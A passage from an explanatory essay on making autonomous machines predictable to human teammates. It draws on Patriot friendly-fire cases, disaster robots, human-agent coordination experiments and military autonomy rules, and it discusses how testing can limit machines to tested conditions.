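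The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several weaknesses combined:

- The computer's criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile sold worldwide, so they were very broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them.
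- The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered Patriot's electronic query, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second method of identification.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the other aircraft nearby.
- The crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

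The Patriot crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew knew what Patriot would do with a track that met its criteria, but they did not foresee that a friendly aircraft coming in to land could meet those criteria, so they failed to predict when the system would be wrong.

After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) says that the officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But in automatic mode, a launcher could fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a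 US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. On this account, the officer made the same kind of mistake as the pilot at Bangalore, whose new altitude setting also triggered a change he had not intended.

The official account is different. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch. If the command centre meant to fire, confusion about the mode can't explain the shot. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, knew the case well because he led work on operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. But he had warned against automatic mode since 1992, which may have made him readier to blame it. In both accounts, the people involved believed there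 was a missile when there was none.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, identified three shortcomings: poor electronic identification, poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and largely automatic operation that suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. At that ratio, a system that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would make about four such mistakes for every nine real missiles. An operator who trusted the system because it was right 99.99 per cent of the time would badly overestimate the chance that an alarm signalled a real missile.

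The inquiries and later studies disagree about the remedy. The board recommended more control by operators. Hawley doubts this is enough, because people are poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then taking over within a minute. He reports that the Army later taught operators to question the system's classifications, but that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the problem further back, to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. These explanations are compatible, since operators who had more say in the software might also have understood it better.

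Friendly forces could not always predict what Patriot would do either. FlightGlobal reports that an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system targeted the jet. According to the Defense Science Board, the F-16 fired because the battery was believed to be an enemy one.

### Are disasters really different?

None of these causes of surprise is unique to disasters. The Kilauea pilot forgot an altitude limit much as the 737 crew forgot their cruising altitude, and airline crews also have little time. Much disaster work is less urgent than it sounds. A drone that maps flood damage for tomorrow's plan can surprise its pilot several times without hurting anyone. The danger seems to depend on how many of the conditions occur together and how tightly the tasks are linked, and a routine kitchen fire can be worse in both respects than the week after a hurricane.

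Murphy's comparison of Kilauea and Hurricane Michael only weakly supports the view that the emergency itself is the main problem. She describes three episodes at Kilauea, where the team was exhausted, and two at Michael, where the work was more regular. But the near-collision, probably the most dangerous of the five, happened at Michael. Five episodes are too few to separate the effects of fatigue from those of unfamiliar software or new colleagues.

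Most of the other evidence comes from case reports, which people write when something has gone wrong, or from simulations in which nobody can get hurt. The case reports show convincingly how a surprise can lead to harm, but not how often it does or whether the same surprise does more harm at a disaster than elsewhere. To test whether disaster conditions make a surprise more harmful, researchers could expose the same crews and drones to the same unexpected event in a training building, with and without smoke, time pressure and a working radio, and compare the delay and the number of near misses.

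There is also a strong argument for sending in a robot that people can't fully predict, because it can search places too dangerous for rescuers. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, small robots went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, compared with 2 metres for a camera on a pole. They entered spaces that were too small for a person or a dog, still burning, or at risk of collapse. They found remains but no survivors, and no rescuer had to crawl in to look. Murphy makes a similar point about Kilauea, where losing a drone over the lava would have mattered much less than evacuating people safely.

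People steered all the World Trade Center robots by remote control, so the robots' record there is better evidence for using robots than for making them autonomous. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) that her group first assumed all its robots would be autonomous, but found that people and robots had to work together because disasters differ so much.

A rough calculation shows how much unpredictability a crew might accept. Suppose a firefighter has a 2 per cent chance of serious injury each time she searches a damaged room. A robot searches instead, but in 5 per cent of rooms it does something unexpected and she has to go in and finish the job. If that is as dangerous as an ordinary search, her average risk falls to 0.1 per cent per room. The robot would make her worse off only if finishing the job were more than 20 times as dangerous as an ordinary search. But this calculation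 includes only the risk to the firefighter. If the robot misses an unconscious person and reports the room empty, nobody goes in, so the officer also needs to know in which kinds of room it is likely to miss someone.

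## How can a machine be made easier to anticipate?

A drone's designers make most of the decisions that determine how well a crew can predict it before it ever reaches a fire. They choose what its display shows, when it requests help and which partners it is trained with. The crew can add its own training, and whoever sends the drone can keep it out of conditions it hasn't been tested in. Researchers have tried all of these approaches, but they have more often measured whether people like or trust the machine than whether people can predict it.

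### Designing around dependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that dividing a job between people and machines task by task, as engineers often do, leaves out the coordination between the tasks. Their method starts with the points where a person and a robot depend on each other. Some dependencies are "hard" because the job can't go ahead without help, as when a drone needs a firefighter to open a door. Others are "soft" because help would make the work faster or more reliable, as when the drone warns her about a hot ceiling.

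Each dependency that the designers decide to support creates requirements for observability, predictability and directability. Johnson and colleagues call a party predictable when others can reasonably rely on its actions in planning their own. The requirements apply to the people as well as the robot, and designers aim to provide enough of each quality, not as much as possible. A drone that reported everything it sensed would be highly observable, but its teammates could miss the one message that mattered.

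The designers find the dependencies by filling in a table:

1. They break the job into subtasks and give each one a row.
2. Beside each subtask, they list the capacities it requires, such as seeing an obstacle or judging whether the robot can cross it.
3. They add a group of columns for each way of sharing the work, with one party as the performer and the others as supporters.
4. They colour each cell according to how well that party could perform or support the subtask.

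| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must supply what is missing |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Can't help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from a 2001 thesis by Fong. The robot could steer round obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive through one. For that judgement, the robot is rated yellow as the performer (capable but not fully reliable), and a person is rated yellow as the supporter (able to improve reliability). If the designers want the person to help, she must be able to see the obstacle (observability), her answer must change what the robot does (directability), and the robot must ask her before it goes on (predictability). Fong met all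 three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. The person would also need to know that the robot decided for itself if nobody answered in time.

The best evidence for the method comes from a 2013 competition organized by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Twenty-six teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a link with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Johnson and colleagues' team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This often failed because the robot couldn't check its grip and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay.

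The team then let the operator play the recording one step at a time, while a display showed what the robot would do next. This made the robot predictable, but an operator who foresaw a mistake could only abandon the attempt and record a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step, which made the predictions much more useful. The team used 50 recordings over five attempts at the hose task. Eight of the recordings failed, and the operator recovered each time.

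The team also let the operator move a virtual arm before the real one, and the virtual arm turned red if the robot couldn't reach that position. The operator used it for 99 per cent of arm commands, but three of the five attempts would have failed without the older joint-by-joint controls, which handled the other 1 per cent.

The team came first with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. But there was no control group, so better walking software or a more skilled operator might explain the win. The operator also worked at a screen and had up to 30 minutes for each attempt. A firefighter on the stairs can't review a drone's next movements one by one, so she would need a simpler signal, such as a light that comes on before the drone enters the stairwell.

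### Showing what the machine will do next

A robot can reveal its goal without a display by moving legibly, that is, in a way that lets an observer quickly infer the goal. In 2015 Dragan and colleagues reported that people collaborated more fluently with a robot that moved legibly than with one that moved the way someone who already knew its goal would expect. That makes sense if the partner doesn't know the goal in advance. But legible movement often takes more room, and a drone in a narrow stairwell can't swing out to one side to show which door it is heading for. Legible movement also can't help a firefighter who is facing the other way or can't see through the smoke.

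A display can show more than a movement can, such as what the machine will do after it arrives. In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) tested this with a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Sixty people each played 50 short games with an agent that followed a simple planning program. Half of the participants could see the agent's intentions, from its overall goal down to its next movement.

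People who saw the agent's intentions trusted it more and gave it more credit for the team's work. They also pressed fewer keys, which suggests they left more to the agent. Both groups' scores improved with practice, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

The score may not have changed because people had little to gain from coordinating with this agent. Scores rose with the number of actions the person took and fell as the agent's perceived contribution grew. Le Guillou and colleagues suggest that people did better by acting on their own than by trying to coordinate. If so, a display that encouraged them to rely on the agent was unlikely to raise the score. Getting the same score with fewer key presses might still help a firefighter who has other things to do, although the difference in key presses only just reached statistical significance.

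An agent can also show what it believes about its partner. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) analysed results from 279 people who each walked a character to one of several numbered stations. An agent had to work out which station the person was heading to and bring the right tool. One group could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, another could see them by pressing a button, and a third never saw them.

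Whenever the person moved away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. It set off once a station's probability passed 0.95. Suppose two stations remain, each with a probability of 0.5. A single step away from one reduces its share to 0.025, and after rescaling the other has:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.025) ≈ 0.952

That is just enough for the agent to commit itself.

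The three groups did not differ significantly in steps taken, time needed or satisfaction, and seeing the agent's beliefs did not add to participants' mental workload. The paper's claim that sharing beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration is based on participants' written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. About 36 per cent of those who never saw the agent's beliefs described being confused by it, while 49 per cent of those who always saw them described deliberately trying to influence it. These comments are weaker evidence than the difference in trust that Le Guillou and colleagues measured. The display may have added little because people could already see whether the agent was waiting or had set off.

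Amitai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pérez-D'Arpino and others in which a robot shared its intentions with people. Trust and perceived collaboration improved, but performance did not improve significantly.

Intention displays may still be useful in a fire, since these results come from games in which a wrong guess wasted a few seconds and hurt nobody. Neither experiment reports how well people could predict the agent's next action, so it isn't clear whether the displays failed to improve prediction or whether better prediction failed to improve the score. Testing people's predictions with and without the display could settle this. The increase in trust could also be harmful. If a display makes people trust a machine more without helping the team do better, they may rely on it when they shouldn't.

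### Previewing a plan

An agent built on a language model can write a step-by-step plan before carrying it out with software tools. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used such an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The study varied how much people took part in the planning and in the execution.

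Taking part could help people correct a flawed plan or fix an error during execution, which improved the agent's performance. But it added to their mental workload and made them less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Taking part also did not make their trust better match whether the outcome was correct. He and colleagues think this may be because the agent's plans looked plausible even when they were wrong.

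A preview of a machine's plan helps a teammate predict what it will do, but may make it harder to predict whether it will succeed. If an officer reads that a drone will search the fourth floor, then the third, and then return, she can foresee its route but not whether it will find everyone. A plan that relies on an internal staircase that has collapsed may look just as sensible as one based on an up-to-date map. Listing the plan's assumptions would make it more useful, because the officer might know that one of them is false. The drone also needs to send her the new plan whenever it makes a change, or she will base her predictions on an outdated one.

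### Letting people set the behaviour

People may find a machine easier to anticipate if they have chosen how it behaves. McDonald and Gonzalez, whose Overcooked agent had visible settings, built those settings into its training with a method they call behaviour shaping. An ordinary agent in this game earns a reward whenever the team delivers a dish. Theirs also earned or lost reward for what it did itself:

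reward = team's deliveries + w₁ × own deliveries + w₂ × onions it put in pots + w₃ × dishes it plated

At the start of each practice game, the program drew the three weights at random and showed them to the agent. A large positive w₂ rewarded the agent for handling onions, and a negative w₂ penalised it. Over many games, a single agent learned to play under almost any combination of weights. People could then control its behaviour by setting the weights, which the screen labelled "Discourage" (−1), "Neutral" (0) and "Encourage" (1). One of the two controls covered both delivering and plating.

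In each kitchen, the 116 participants played three rounds with an agent whose settings they chose, three with one whose settings they could see but not change, and three with one whose settings were hidden. They found the agent more predictable when they could see its settings. Being able to choose the settings as well made almost no difference to predictability ratings (0.01 points on the 21-step scale), but it raised ratings of the agent's effectiveness by 0.94 points and of participants' enjoyment by 0.83. For the last round, participants were most likely to pick the agent they could control.

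People rated an agent as less predictable, less effective and less enjoyable when they thought it had not followed its settings. Their ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment fell further when they had chosen the settings themselves.

Such a setting only changes what the agent tends to do. An agent with "Discourage" set for onions may still put one in a pot if the team would otherwise deliver nothing. A firefighter who has told a drone to avoid the stairs needs to know whether that is a preference or a rule. Designers also have to decide in advance which behaviours people can adjust, and they may leave out the one that matters at a particular fire. An officer could choose two or three settings before the drone takes off, but is unlikely to have time to change them while directing a rescue.

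### Training agents for unfamiliar partners

Agents trained only with copies of themselves tend to develop private conventions, so several training methods change whom an agent practises with or how it interprets a partner's moves.

One approach is to train the machine with many different partners. McDonald and Gonzalez describe a method by Strouse and others, who trained an agent with a population of partners that differed in their neural networks, random starting points and amounts of experience. Half-trained partners hesitate and make mistakes, so the agent learns to work with partners who do the same. Behaviour shaping produces similar variety within one agent, because each new set of weights makes the agent's copy play differently.

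In a separate experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez tested whether that variety helps, with every control hidden and set to neutral. Fifty-nine people played 45-second rounds with a self-play agent and with one trained by behaviour shaping, then said which they preferred. Teams with the behaviour-shaping agent delivered significantly more dishes in four of the five kitchens, and most people preferred it in those four.

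The exception was a kitchen in which one cook passes supplies across a counter and the other does all the cooking, plating and delivering. The random weights affected only the second cook's work, so they added no useful variety to the first cook's role. They may have made that role harder to learn, because the second cook sometimes had a reason not to use the supplies. Varied training therefore helps only if it varies the behaviour that a human partner will vary. A drone that had practised with simulated firefighters who walked at different speeds but never turned back would be unprepared for one who turned back.

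Other-play, a method developed by Hu and others, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices. Suppose two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play will settle on one of the nine, but chance determines which. If two agents from separate training runs are then paired, they will match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. In other-play, the program shuffles the labels of the nine equivalent levers separately for each partner, so the partners can't learn to agree on "lever four". The 0.9-point lever is the only one both can identify, and two agents from separate runs that choose it will score 0.9 every time.

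The program can shuffle only the features that designers have identified as interchangeable, and people may not see those features as interchangeable. If nine identical levers were in a row, many people would probably expect a partner to choose the first or the middle one. An agent trained to treat all nine as equivalent could miss this convention, even though its human partner considers it obvious.

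Off-belief learning, which produced some of the best-rated agents in the Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, changes how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. A first-level agent treats those moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. If the partner hints that a card is red, the agent infers only that the card is red. A second-level agent interprets its partner's moves as those of a first-level agent, and so on. Any conventions develop step by step from the facts of the game, so separate training runs should arrive at similar ones. However, a low-level agent ignores useful hints that experienced human players would understand.

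Designers can also record people playing and train an agent alongside a model that imitates them, which worked well for Carroll and colleagues in Overcooked and for Kantack in Hanabi. But the model learns the habits of the people recorded, and a fire crew from another city may move differently. Recordings of crews working around drones in burning buildings are also rare, while students playing a cooking game are easy to record.

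Only some of these methods make the agent easier to predict. Other-play and off-belief learning remove some of the arbitrary habits that a stranger could not foresee. Training with varied or imitated partners mainly teaches the agent to adapt to whatever the person does. That can be enough in a kitchen, where the agent can step aside. But a firefighter who is about to close a door still needs to know what the drone will do, however well it adapts to her.

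### Training together and keeping what people learn

A crew can learn a machine's habits by working with it, but experience alone may not prepare them for its failures. In Cooke's simulated drone missions, crews got worse at overcoming failures as the missions went on. Joint practice should teach crews how to handle failures, such as a lost radio link or a drone that stops responding. As noted earlier, practicing with disruptions prepared human teams well for new situations, but no one has yet shown that it works as well with an autonomous teammate.

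CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on military AI from a Washington think tank, recommends bringing autonomous systems into training and exercises from the first day. It argues that such software stays suited to the way units work only if they use it for a long time. It also recommends evaluating how each system behaves and where it fails. This advice is based on the development of military software in Ukraine and Russia, not on a controlled comparison.

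Joint training takes time that emergency crews often lack, and it can't help people who meet for the first time at a disaster. What crews learn in training also has to remain true after the machine's software is updated. The method that Bansal and colleagues used to make updates compatible is based only on whether an answer is right. For a drone, engineers could replay 1,000 recorded situations with both versions of its software and compare what each does. If the two act differently in 40 of them, the crew could practise those 40 before the update is installed. This test would also detect an update that changes which door the drone goes through without changing its success rate.

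Keeping an update compatible can preserve bad behavior as well as good. If a drone always flies too close to people's heads, the crew will have learned to duck, but the designers should still correct the fault and tell everyone about the change.

### Limiting use to tested conditions

None of these methods makes a machine predictable everywhere, so some rules limit where and how people may use it. Military rules set these limits most explicitly.

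The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces start using them. A substantial change to a system can require a new review. Testing must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions. In its summary of the directive, the Department of Defense says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as a commentary in War on the Rocks points out.

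These rules are under revision, so the 2023 requirements may not stay in force for long. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, and the deadline fell on 3 September. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would also write the requirement for appropriate human judgment into law.

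Under the US approach, officials can approve an unusual weapon if testing and review satisfy them. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has instead called on states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, however useful those weapons are. Both approaches still require somebody to decide how much predictability is enough.

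In the UNIDIR study, Holland Michel asks what level of predictability is appropriate for each use of a system, and how anyone can be sure the system reaches it. The study includes several proposals for acting on these questions. In the Turing Institute report, Taddeo and colleagues make eight recommendations, including common standards for teams of people and machines, certification of how predictable an AI system is, and audits of the teams that use it. They also want officials to count unpredictability as a drawback when deciding whether to use such a team.

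Where some unpredictability remains, Taddeo and colleagues recommend adapting a safety engineering rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires an organization to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. They would accept less risk where the possible harm is greater. Under such a rule, a fire service might accept a drone that sometimes takes an odd route over an empty car park but not one that does so on an occupied staircase. Taddeo and colleagues say the rule would not be enough on its own.

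### Can testing cover an open-ended setting?

The main objection to relying on tested conditions is that nobody can test every condition. Taddeo and colleagues argue that developers can't account for every source of error or every behaviour that may emerge. Even if a burning building is described by only 20 two-state features, such as whether a door is open or shut, there are more than a million combinations.

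Testers don't have to try every combination if they can sample the conditions in which the machine will be used. If n independent trials produce no surprises, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the machine's true surprise rate is below about 3 ÷ n. The storm rescue team with 20 handovers needed a machine that surprised it no more than once in 390 handovers. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 1,170 handovers in a row without a surprise. A fire service could run that many in a year of exercises.

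But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real missions, and the objection is strongest on this point. A thousand clean handovers in a training tower are weak evidence of how a machine will behave in a collapsed block of flats. Testing Patriot against missiles would not have revealed that a Tornado coming in to land could match its criteria for a missile. In Murphy's experience, every disaster brings some surprise in perception, which suggests that disaster crews will often work in conditions the trials didn't cover.

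Designers can make the machine recognize when it has left those conditions and then do something simple, such as landing or asking for help. They can't test every situation that might trigger this response, but they can test the response itself thoroughly, and a crew can learn it quickly. This works only if the machine notices the change, and even a simple response can cause trouble. When San Francisco's traffic lights failed, Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections across the city.

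Another reply is that a crew can tolerate some untested behaviour from a drone if they can see what it is doing and stop it, as the operator in the robotics competition did when a recorded grasp went wrong. This works only if a person has enough time to notice and respond. The operator had minutes, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute and too little information to use that time well.

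An officer could also apply different limits to different jobs. She might let a drone fly an untested route through a part of the building she has cleared of people, where an unexpected move would at worst lose her the drone, but allow only well-tested behaviour on the staircase. She would have to track her crew's location, and the drone's data on the boundary of the cleared area would have to be as accurate as hers.
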